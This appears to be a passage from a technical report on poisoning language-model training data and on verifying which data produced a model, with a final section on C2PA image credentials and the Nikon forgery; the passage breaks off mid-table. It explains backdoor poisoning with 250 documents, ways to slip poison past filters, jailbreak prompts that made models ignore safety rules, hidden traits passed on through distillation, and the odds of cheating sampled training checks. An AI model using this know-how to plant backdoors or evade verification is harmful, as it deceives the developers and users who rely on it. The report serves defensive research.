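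Neither defence helps against an edit that looks fine to human reviewers.

Provenance can still help developers clean up a poisoned dataset. If the record includes each article's source address and collection time, not just a hash, a developer can identify which revisions went into the dataset, consult Wikipedia's public edit history months later, and drop the revisions that editors have since undone.

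Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text used to train language models, is harder to protect. Nobody reviews the pages before Common Crawl copies them, so there is no trusted original to compare the copies with, and most websites have no editors who check for vandalism.

### How few documents an attack needs

Earlier work on poisoned language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

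They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean data. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this using perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

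The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest ones, but this didn't protect them. The poison made up 420,000 of their 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for other behaviors. They taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. In the Llama test, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

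The result matters because poisoning doesn't get harder as datasets grow, and may get easier, since a bigger dataset has more places to hide 250 documents. But people often read too much into the number. Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and easy to notice once someone uses the trigger. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would teach a model to insert a vulnerability into one particular company's code. The study covered models only up to 13 billion parameters and didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers also put the poisoned documents directly into the training set, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them there.

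### Getting past crawlers and filters

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They took pages from Common Crawl, replaced real comments with poisoned ones on their own copies, and ran the pages through the text extraction and filtering that developers use for open models. Three things have to go right for the attacker:

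- The page has a comment section (3.4% of pages).
- The comment survives when software extracts the text (71.9% of those).
- The page passes the language and quality filters (5.5% of those).

Multiplying these gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the final dataset, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages chosen at random, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comment sections. However, the 3.4% includes sites that require an account to post, and the calculation assumes that the crawler visits the page after the comment appears and before a moderator deletes it.

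The poisoning attacks that work best in the laboratory may be less effective in practice. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks like the one in the 250-document study but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in natural language. They also trained small models on comments that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models came to prefer the favored company, but later instruction training removed much of this preference. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

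### Poison in real datasets

People have deliberately put bad material where crawlers will find it, and some of it has reached public datasets. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the firmest evidence of this because the researchers downloaded the archived pages and checked their contents. They studied tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers, including Poison Fountain, which serves fluent text and code with deliberate errors, and Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of computer-generated pages.

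Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three such sites between January and June 2026, only 14 of them from Poison Fountain. One Nepenthes page also reached FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models. These are tiny amounts, and Zhang and colleagues don't show that the documents changed any model's behavior.

Their tests of the filters are more worrying. About two-thirds of the Poison Fountain code they examined by hand had a real defect, such as reversed logic. Yet 93.6% of Poison Fountain code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of genuine code from GitHub. For text from a crawler trap, adding a period to the end of each paragraph raised the share that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. Such filters check whether a document looks like good writing or valid code, and the people making the poison can run the same filters before they publish.

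Propaganda is a larger source. According to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, the web archive Common Crawl held about 40,000 English-language items from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". Its evidence shows Pravda items in Common Crawl but not in a model's training data, because the model it tested, Llama 3.1 405B, predates most of the network's output.

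Given the opening sentence of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT, that model completed the article almost word for word, so it had probably trained on a copy. But DFRLab couldn't get it to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. A page's presence in the archive therefore doesn't guarantee that it was in the training set, and a model that can reproduce an article doesn't necessarily treat its claims as true. A source record would be accurate for all of these pages, and a developer could use it to exclude the whole domain, but it would miss copies of the same text on other sites.

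The "Basilisk Venom" report, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), makes a bolder claim on weaker evidence. It describes a prompt that made DeepSeek's R1 model ignore its safety rules, apparently while the model had no web access. Pliny is known for jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions, and had published a collection of them on GitHub covering more than 25 models. The prompt told R1 to research what Pliny had written about "liberating" AI and then to liberate itself. Because this worked, Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the collection and that this had poisoned the model.

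DeepSeek may well have trained on the GitHub collection, since GitHub is a common source of training data. But nobody inspected that data, and the "confirmation" in the report is Figueroa's own post on X. The report also doesn't describe a comparison that would distinguish poisoning from an ordinary jailbreak, such as running the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's. If the model still broke its rules, the GitHub collection would be irrelevant.

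Live web search could explain a similar case involving Alibaba's Qwen. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a researcher at the security company Cato Networks who said Qwen had looked up Pliny's page during the conversation and followed the instructions there, rather than learning them from its training data. That wouldn't explain the DeepSeek case if the model really was offline. With a good provenance record, DeepSeek could quickly check whether its training data included Pliny's repository by searching for the repository's address.

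### Data that another model wrote

Developers often train a "student" model on text that a "teacher" model generated, which they call distillation. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up the teacher's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

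1. The researchers tell the teacher, in its system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), that it loves cats. They then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train the student on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

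A content filter can't catch this because the data doesn't mention cats. Students can also inherit more serious traits this way. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, list misalignment among them.

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the teacher and student share the same starting weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified version shows why the content doesn't matter. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. On a given input, their outputs then differ by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A training step of size *η* that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between that change and Δ is

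Δᵀ(*ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η*|*J*Δ|² ≥ 0.

This can't be negative, whatever the input, so a step of training on number lists can't move the student away from the teacher. But the argument covers only one small step and doesn't show how much of any particular trait the student picks up.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behavior. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small adapter, and only for some adapter sizes. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. But they studied only open-weight models, and Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose fine-tuning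 method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

A related attack works without shared starting weights. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model with a hidden preference write short, ordinary answers to ordinary questions. The preference passed to student models from other families and generally survived even when another model paraphrased every answer or a filter was given exact details of the attack. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of the data and of the finished model.

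Provenance can help here because it doesn't depend on seeing anything wrong in the text. If a developer discovers that a teacher was misaligned, records of the generating model identify every dataset it generated. These records should include the system prompt as well as the model's name and hash. In the cat experiment, the teacher was an ordinary public model whose preference for cats came entirely from the prompt, so a record with only the hash would not have revealed the preference.

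The record also makes it possible to look for traits that nobody has noticed yet. Egan and colleagues take several datasets from one teacher, train the same base model on each separately, and compare the changes in the weights. A hidden trait should push the weights in about the same direction every time, while the effect of the task varies with the dataset. Their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

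*S*⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change and *S* measures how much the changes vary. Roughly speaking, this divides each direction's average by its variance. Suppose a trait has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01, while coding skill has an average of 5 and a variance of 4. The results are 100 and 1.25, so the trait stands out although its effect on the weights was smaller.

The method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person has to exaggerate that direction in the model and see what changes. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model. The method also requires knowing which datasets came from the same teacher, and a developer who collected them from the web won't know that unless somebody kept a record.

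### What the multinational guidance recommends

The May 2025 guidance draws heavily on Carlini and colleagues. Its main measures meet different attacks:

| Measure | Attack it meets | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Curators hash every item, and users check at download | Split-view poisoning | Poison that was there before hashing |
| Curators download items again from time to time and review changes | Split-view poisoning | Changes between checks |
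| Snapshots run in random order or wait for review | Frontrunning | Edits that reviewers miss |
| Developers trust only image-caption pairs that appear on many sites | Poisoned pages in general crawls | An attacker with many sites |
| Whoever revises the data signs the revision in an append-only database | Tampering after collection | Mistaken or dishonest signers |
| Software removes statistical outliers before training | Poison that looks unusual | Natural-looking text and subliminal traits |
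| Suppliers certify their datasets and models | Known poison from upstream | Poison nobody has found |

The guidance also says developers should verify the database's certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails. NSA asks suppliers only for a certificate that their data contains no *known* compromised material, which an honest supplier could sign for a dataset with 250 undiscovered bad documents.

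The guidance suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference to their backdoors. The advice can still help against some attacks, since the one in *Phantom Transfer* did depend on the percentage of poisoned data, but developers usually won't know which kind they face.

Under the guidance, organizations should not use web-crawl data they can't vet, at least until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Few language model developers could follow this. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set, and all of those in FineWeb. It would be more practical to keep the source address and collection time for every page, so that developers can remove a bad source from the next training run. Removing the source doesn't undo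 its effect on models already trained on it, and a record of the stored data doesn't prove that the developer trained on exactly that data.

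## Proving which data produced a model

Even if a developer publishes a dataset with a hash for every document and weights with a valid signature, a user can't tell whether that dataset produced those weights. The developer may have trained on extra data, left some out, or edited the weights afterwards. A reproducible build can often settle this kind of question for open-source software, but *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) explains why that doesn't work for language models. Very few organizations could afford to repeat the training, and a repeat would almost certainly produce different weights anyway.

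The weights differ because of rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 comes to 1. GPUs add up long lists of numbers in whatever order their parallel threads finish, and the tiny differences build up over thousands of training steps. Developers can force a fixed order, but this adds overhead, which *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

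Researchers have tried three ways to link a model's weights to its training data without repeating the whole training run. They replay a sample of the steps, prove the computation cryptographically, or train inside hardware that signs a record of what it ran.

### Replaying part of the run

Each training step computes new weights and a new optimizer state from the current weights, a batch of data, and the current optimizer state (mostly running averages that help determine how far to move each weight). Anyone who has the inputs to one step can redo that step and compare the result, without redoing the others.

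Jia and colleagues built Proof-of-Learning on this idea in 2021. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it, the developer periodically saves a snapshot of the weights, along with a record of which data came next, and a verifier later replays some segments of the training. Frequent snapshots take a lot of storage. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put one snapshot of a 405-billion-parameter model at about 810 GB, so saving 100 consecutive steps takes 81 TB. The method also has security problems. Zingg and colleagues call it fragile, citing a 2023 paper whose title describes it as "more broken than you think".

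In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud published tools for Proof-of-Training-Data, which use the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on text it has just trained on. If a developer claims that a batch came just before a snapshot, the snapshot should do unusually well on that batch. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that adding undeclared data doesn't erase the marks left by the declared data. In their tests, the method was fairly fast but couldn't reliably detect added data, which is where a developer would hide poison.

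Replay has since worked for a whole model, though a small one. Zingg and colleagues mention OPEN-1B, a model with about a billion parameters whose 2026 training run was fully auditable, but say that this kind of checking requires the verifier to have a lot of computing power.

### What Witnesses records at each step

Liu and Sharma's system, Witnesses, runs the replays on the trainer's own machines during training. A protected program writes the results into a signed record called a tape. A verifier can later check the tape using a single core of an ordinary processor.

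The tape begins with a hash of the starting weights and optimizer state, a hash of the training program, and a one-time number that identifies the run. Each step then goes like this:

1. **Record the inputs.** The protected program stores fingerprints of the current weights, the optimizer state and the batch.
2. **Record the result.** After the update, it stores fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
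3. **Draw a number.** It hashes these entries together with the earlier tape and some secret material, and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is no higher than the check rate, which was 0.01 in the experiments, the step gets a replay. The trainer has already committed to a result by then, so they can't cheat only on steps that will escape.
4. **Replay the step if drawn.** The program reruns the declared update on the recorded inputs. It compares the fingerprint of the new weights, the entire optimizer state, and one weight chosen at random.
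5. **Sign the entry.** It links the entry to the previous one with a hash and signs it with a key that it uses only once.

When the trainer saves a model for release, the program also hashes the complete weights, which ties the published file to the tape. The verifier checks the signatures, the draws and the replay results, and confirms that each step starts with the same fingerprints the previous step ended with.

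The batch gets two fingerprints. One is an ordinary hash of the whole batch. The other is a list of short hashes, one for every run of *L* consecutive tokens. For tokens *d*₁ to *d_L*, each short hash is

*d*₁*a*^(*L*−1) + *d*₂*a*^(*L*−2) + … + *d_L* (mod *p*),

where *a* is a fixed number and *p* is a large prime. Someone with a suspect passage can hash it the same way and look for it on the tape, even if the trainer never publishes the data.

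The fingerprint of the weights has to be quick to compute, because the program computes it at every step. Witnesses multiplies each weight matrix *θ* by a fixed, much narrower matrix *Q*, then hashes the product *θQ*. If the trainer secretly adds a change *δ* to one row of weights, the fingerprint misses it only when *δQ* = 0. Liu and Sharma prove that if *Q* has *l* columns, any change the fingerprint misses must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in that row. A trainer therefore can't hide an edit to just a few weights, and the random spot check in step 4 is more likely to hit an edit that alters more weights.

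### The odds of catching a false step

Call a step false if its recorded result isn't what the declared program would produce from the declared data. A checking method is *sound* if false claims have only a small, known chance of passing. In the simplest model, each step gets a replay with independent probability *p*, and a replay always exposes a false step. The chance that *k* false steps all escape is then (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.01:

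| False steps | Chance that all escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 250 | 8% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

Sampling therefore detects cheating reliably only when the cheating affects many steps. If a trainer put 250 undeclared documents, the number that sufficed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' study, into 250 different steps, they would escape detection about 8% of the time. If they put all 250 into one batch, they would escape detection 99% of the time, though the backdoor might not survive the rest of the training. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of data changes big enough to poison a model, but their tests spread the changes evenly over the run.

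A trainer could also keep repeating the run until the draws missed every false step. Witnesses is meant to prevent this by registering each attempt and counting an abandoned run as a failure. Liu and Sharma say cheating would take 100 full training runs on average at this check rate, but that number depends on *k*, the number of false steps. By the simple formula, it is about 20 runs for 300 false steps and barely more than one for a single false step. The rule about abandoned runs therefore matters more than the computation needed to retry.

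The bounds Liu and Sharma prove depend on what the trainer changes. If a false step changes the optimizer state, the simple formula holds, because a replay compares the whole state. Training on undeclared data would normally change the optimizer state, since common optimizers such as Adam keep averages of past updates.

The guarantee is much weaker if the trainer edits the weights directly and leaves the optimizer state as it should be. If the edit also evades the fingerprint, only the spot check on one random weight can catch it. The chance of escape per step is then at most

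1 − *pG*/*N*,

ignoring the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. Here *N* is the number of weights in the model and *G* is the smallest number that such an edit must alter.

Suppose the model has 2 billion weights in rows of 2,000, and *Q* has 20 columns. An edit to every row must change at least 21 weights per row, about 1% of the model. Across 300 false steps, the guaranteed chance of detection is about 3%, compared with 95% under the simple formula. If the edit is confined to a single row, the guaranteed chance falls to about 1 in 32 million. The general theorem must cover that worst case, so on its own it gives a very weak guarantee.

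The worst case may be of little use to an attacker, since an edit must also change the model's behavior in a way the attacker wants. Liu and Sharma tested this on a 100-million-parameter model by searching for edits that would change its output on chosen text while evading the fingerprint. The fingerprint detected every edited model they report. That is encouraging, but other search methods might find edits that evade it. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but the real comparison must tolerate small rounding differences.

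### The program on the trainer's machine

Liu and Sharma want people to be able to trust the training without trusting the trainer, but the protected program that writes the tape runs on the trainer's own machine. Their proofs allow for a version that proves cryptographically that this program ran correctly. The faster version they built instead uses *white-box cryptography*, which scrambles a program so that the machine's owner can't easily extract its keys or alter it. Liu and Sharma assume that this protection works.

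Liu and Sharma gave the packaged software to an AI agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid but false tape. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a full security audit, and a determined trainer would have months to try. Some of the protected code also runs in the same Python process as the trainer's code, and they describe the safeguards there as best-effort.

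The trainer could also hide data in places that the tape doesn't record as data, such as the training program itself, so Witnesses measures the program's size. Any limit on that size would have to be tight, because the poison in the 250-document experiments would fit in roughly a megabyte. The starting weights are a bigger problem. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier can inspect them for anything hidden, which is reasonable if they are random numbers generated from a public seed. For fine-tuning, however, the starting point is a finished model, and inspection can't reliably show whether it has a backdoor.

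The reported overhead is low. Liu and Sharma tested a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two H100 GPUs with a 1% check rate, and training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. They measured this over 100 million tokens, while a full run for a model of that size, at 20 tokens per parameter, would use about 40 billion. Nobody has tried the system on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which train on thousands of GPUs.

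### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim for training as proving that a developer trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about the model or the data. The developer commits to a dataset by publishing a value, much like a hash, that fixes the data without showing it.

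A proof that covers every training step doesn't rely on sampling, which could miss cheating, or on trust in a scrambled program. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme in which the proof would fail if the developer swapped in a forbidden example, skipped or reordered an update, or changed a training setting.

The drawback is that these proofs are slow to produce. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that needs about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model, even though the step changes only a small adapter. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take almost three days. Proving ordinary training takes even longer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an old and fairly small image network. These proofs also use exact whole-number arithmetic, so they cover a slightly different computation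 from the one the GPU performed.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that would avoid both problems. The developer commits to intermediate results during training, devices on the network record what the machines send each other, and the developer then proves only the steps an auditor picks. They estimate this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and a prototype would take about 36 months. Nobody has built the system yet, and they list 13 open problems, though they state in their title that such verification "is possible".

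Cheaper systems exist, but they prove less. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, leave out the training steps and try to tie the model to its dataset directly. An authority such as a hospital hashes a dataset and signs the hash along with a description. A provider fine-tunes a base model and computes the change in each layer's weights, Δ*W*. The provider also derives a random-looking vector *v* from secret values linked to the signature, and calculates

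*B* = ⟨Δ*W*, *v*⟩,

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Each answer from the model then comes with a proof that the signature is genuine, that Δ*W* is the difference between the two sets of weights, and that *B* is correct.

The proof doesn't establish Namazi and colleagues' claim that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data, because none of the proved statements depends on how the provider arrived at Δ*W*. A provider who had the hospital's signed dataset but trained on something else could calculate *v* and *B* in the same way, and the proof would pass. The security theorem doesn't rule this out, because its definition of a forged proof covers only cases where the authority never signed the dataset's description. Namazi and colleagues suggest adding a separate proof that the provider trained the model correctly.

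ZKPROV's proof times are also unclear. ZKPROV reports 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on a laptop for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 800 medical questions, but its comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds. It also reports the same six timings, to the hundredth of a millisecond, for an experiment that varied the number of layers and another that varied the number of datasets.

Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT proves a model's test score, although its name includes "proof of training". The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves how well the model did on them. Because the developer commits to the weights first, it can't tune the model to the test. The resulting proof is closer to a signed evaluation than to a record of the training data. It took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, counting only the operations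 that Liang and colleagues measured, and the time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) groups this kind of proof with audits, separately from proofs of each training update.

### Training inside attested hardware

Attested training uses the same sealed-off hardware as an attested evaluation, but the signed report contains hashes of the training program, the data it read and the weights it produced. A user can compare these with hashes of the published program, dataset and weights.

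In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built such a system for language models on Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where whoever runs the machine could change them between hashing and training. The system therefore hashes each record as the program reads it. Much as Sentry does, it combines the hashes so that the result doesn't depend on the order of the records.

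The reported overhead is below 11% for common operations. The baseline is confidential computing (running a program in protected hardware) on the same machine, so the overhead compared with unprotected training is probably higher.

Zingg and colleagues say that attested training has so far been practical only for small models and fine-tuning. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current confidential computing as typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Newer hardware may help. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that extend the protected area across several GPUs and encrypt the links between them.

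Developers with older GPUs can combine attestation with replay. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design in which a protected processor keeps the optimizer and the random numbers, sends the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU, and redoes a random sample of them. A GPU that only rarely returned false results could therefore go undetected.

Users of attested training have to trust the chip makers and worry about physical tampering. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security claims. This exclusion matters because a developer who trains in their own data center has physical access to the chips and may be the party the user distrusts.

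| System | What a pass shows | Scale reported | Cost reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | Sampled steps match the declared data and program | 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an adapter update | One fine-tuning step was correct | 13 billion | About 250 seconds per step |
| ZKPROV | The provider has a signed dataset and a committed change in weights | 8 billion | 0.8 to 122 seconds per proof |
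| zkLLMPoT | Committed weights reach a certain score | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the measured operations |
| PAL\*M | An attested program used data with a certain hash | Language models on H100 GPUs | Under 11% for common operations |

### Poison in the declared data

None of these methods checks whether the declared data is itself trustworthy. Suppose an outsider plants 250 poisoned documents in a public dataset, and the developer hashes the dataset and trains on it honestly. Every replay will match, the zero-knowledge proof will verify, and the hardware will sign an accurate report, but the model may still have a backdoor.

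A dishonest developer could exploit this by putting the poison in the declared data. Zingg and colleagues point out that such poison is hard to find even when the data is public. If somebody finds it, the developer can say a third party planted it.

A developer could also poison a model by choosing the order of harmless training data. Zingg and colleagues suggest that developers publish a hash of the dataset, then use a public source of random numbers to select the items and their order. That would limit the developer's control, but users would still need one of the methods above to know that the developer had trained on those items in that order.

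A sound proof would still help show that a model was not trained on undeclared data. A developer who trained on a public benchmark's questions would have to either declare them, where others could find them, or falsify the steps that used them and risk being caught if someone reran those steps. Any poisoned examples would also have to be in the declared data, so investigators would at least know where to look.

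The proof also makes searching for known poisoned data more reliable. A company's own list of its training data may be incomplete, but outsiders could search a Witnesses tape for a poisoned passage and see at which step the model trained on it. The developer could then return to a checkpoint from before that step instead of starting again.

However, the search finds only exact runs of tokens. If a developer has a model rewrite web pages before training, the hashes of a rewritten page won't match those of the original, so the developer would also need a record linking each rewritten page to its source.

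## Content credentials for images, video and text

Cropping a photograph changes its hash, so a hash of the original can't be used to verify the cropped copy. The main provenance standard for media deals with this by having each editing program sign a new record that refers to the previous one. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021. C2PA calls the records Content Credentials. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), the current version of the standard, 2.4, covers common image, video and audio formats, live video, PDFs and Office files. Version 2.3 added plain text files.

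### From the camera to the viewer

Suppose a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, and a newspaper's picture editor crops it. Going by the technical specification that C2PA publishes, and its shorter explainer, the steps are these:

1. The camera writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as when and how it came into existence. The list of actions must include either "created" or "opened".
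2. One assertion contains a hash of the picture's data. C2PA calls this the hard binding, because it ties the record to this exact file.
3. The camera gathers references to the assertions into a "claim" and signs the claim with its private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the camera embeds in the file.
4. The picture editor's software checks that manifest, lists the original photo as an "ingredient", records the crop, and signs a second manifest with a hash of the cropped picture. The file now carries both.
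5. A reader's software checks the newest manifest. It recomputes the hash, verifies the signature, and looks for the issuer of the signer's certificate on the C2PA Trust List.

The reader can't check the older manifest in the same way, because the uncropped picture usually isn't in the file. When the original is added, C2PA has the editing software record whether it matched its manifest, so the reader relies on that software. The history may also have gaps. If somebody retouches the photo in a program that doesn't support the standard, the next program's signature implicitly covers the retouching too.

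The Trust List names the certificate authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software. Since version 2.0, in January 2024, the signer has been a product rather than a person, so the signature can identify the camera app but not who was holding the phone. People and organizations can add their names through an extension. C2PA (2025) describes a second list for the services that time-stamp signatures.

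A checking tool can therefore give two passing results, "valid" and "trusted". "Valid" means the file and its credential are intact, but the signer could be anyone with a homemade certificate. "Trusted" means the signer is also on the Trust List. To get on the list, a product now goes through a conformance program that C2PA launched in June 2025. By mid-May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed.

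C2PA recommends showing content credentials in four layers. The viewer first sees a small icon, then a short summary with the signer and time, then the full history, and finally a forensic view for specialists. C2PA also advises designers to separate "created" assertions, such as a location the camera recorded, from "gathered" ones, such as a caption somebody typed in.

### Accurate records of misleading pictures

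C2PA writes that provenance information "alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true ...". Its specification includes the principle that its standards "SHOULD NOT provide value judgments" about whether provenance data is good or bad. The standards cover only whether the assertions are correctly formed, free from tampering and attached to the right file.

C2PA is less careful on its website, where it tells consumers they can "trust that C2PA data was captured correctly" because a trusted product signed it.

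Even correctly captured data can mislead. A photograph of actors pretending to riot would have a credential with the right camera, time and place. Somebody could also post a real photo of a 2019 flood and write that it happened yesterday. The credential might show the true date to a reader who opened it, but the post's text isn't part of the file. If the photographer types a false caption into the file itself, the signature may cover that caption too.

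A camera that photographs a screen will correctly record that it took a picture, even if the screen shows an AI-generated scene. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a 3D check that can tell a solid subject from a flat image on a display. As of December 2026, the check works for still images but not for video. It can't detect a scene staged with actors, because they are three-dimensional.

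### The Nikon Z6III

In the cases so far, the camera did its job. In 2025 a Nikon camera signed a picture that it had not taken.

At the end of August 2025, Nikon released new firmware for the Z6III, its first product to support the company's authenticity service. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organizations and creators who need a high level of trust. Within days, a Z6III owner named Adam Horshack had found a flaw by testing the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* describes the test:

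1. Horshack photographed a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" with a Z6III that could not sign pictures.
2. Horshack moved the memory card to a second Z6III, which could.
3. On the second camera, Horshack overlaid that picture with a new exposure taken with the lens cap on.
4. The black exposure added nothing visible, so the result looked just like the first picture. The camera signed it, and the public checking site run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group, accepted it as genuine.

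Horshack didn't steal a key or break any cryptography. The camera's own software treated an outside image as something that the camera had captured.

Nikon suspended the service on September 5, according to a notice quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). But the suspension only stopped people from installing new certificates, and cameras that already had one could keep signing. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Horshack next converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane into Nikon's raw format and got the camera to sign it. The signed image was an exact digital copy, so it had no visible signs of being photographed from a screen.

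Nikon then said it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports. Revocation only affects people whose software checks for it, and heise online's *Photo news* notes that other verification sites still accepted the forged images. Validators check whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing, so a revocation that counts only from the day it is issued leaves earlier forgeries with a trusted time stamp valid. Backdating the revocation also invalidates genuine photographs taken in the period it covers.

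Horshack also found that some of the camera data in a signed file could be overwritten without breaking the credential, according to Canon Rumors' *Nikon Temporarily Suspends Z6III Content Credential Program*. This may be because version 2.2 of the specification lets the hash exclude a file's ordinary metadata. The signed manifest is therefore a more reliable source for when a photo was taken than the date in the file's general properties.

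Nikon's new product was not the only one to fail. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a phone running Google's Pixel Camera app signed an AI-generated image as an unedited photograph. The app holds the highest security rating in C2PA's program.

### When the credential is missing

A file without a credential may be a fake, a genuine photo from an older camera, or a genuine photo that lost its credential in transit. C2PA's advice on such files is not entirely consistent. Its explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and adds that nobody should judge a file purely on that basis. Its deployment guidance tells readers to be cautious about content with "missing or invalid" credentials, which groups files that have no credential with files whose credential is broken.

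How much a missing credential means depends on how common credentials are. Suppose that 1,000 genuine photos and 100 fakes reach a platform, and that none of the fakes has a credential:

| Genuine photos that still have a credential | Share of fakes among files without one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
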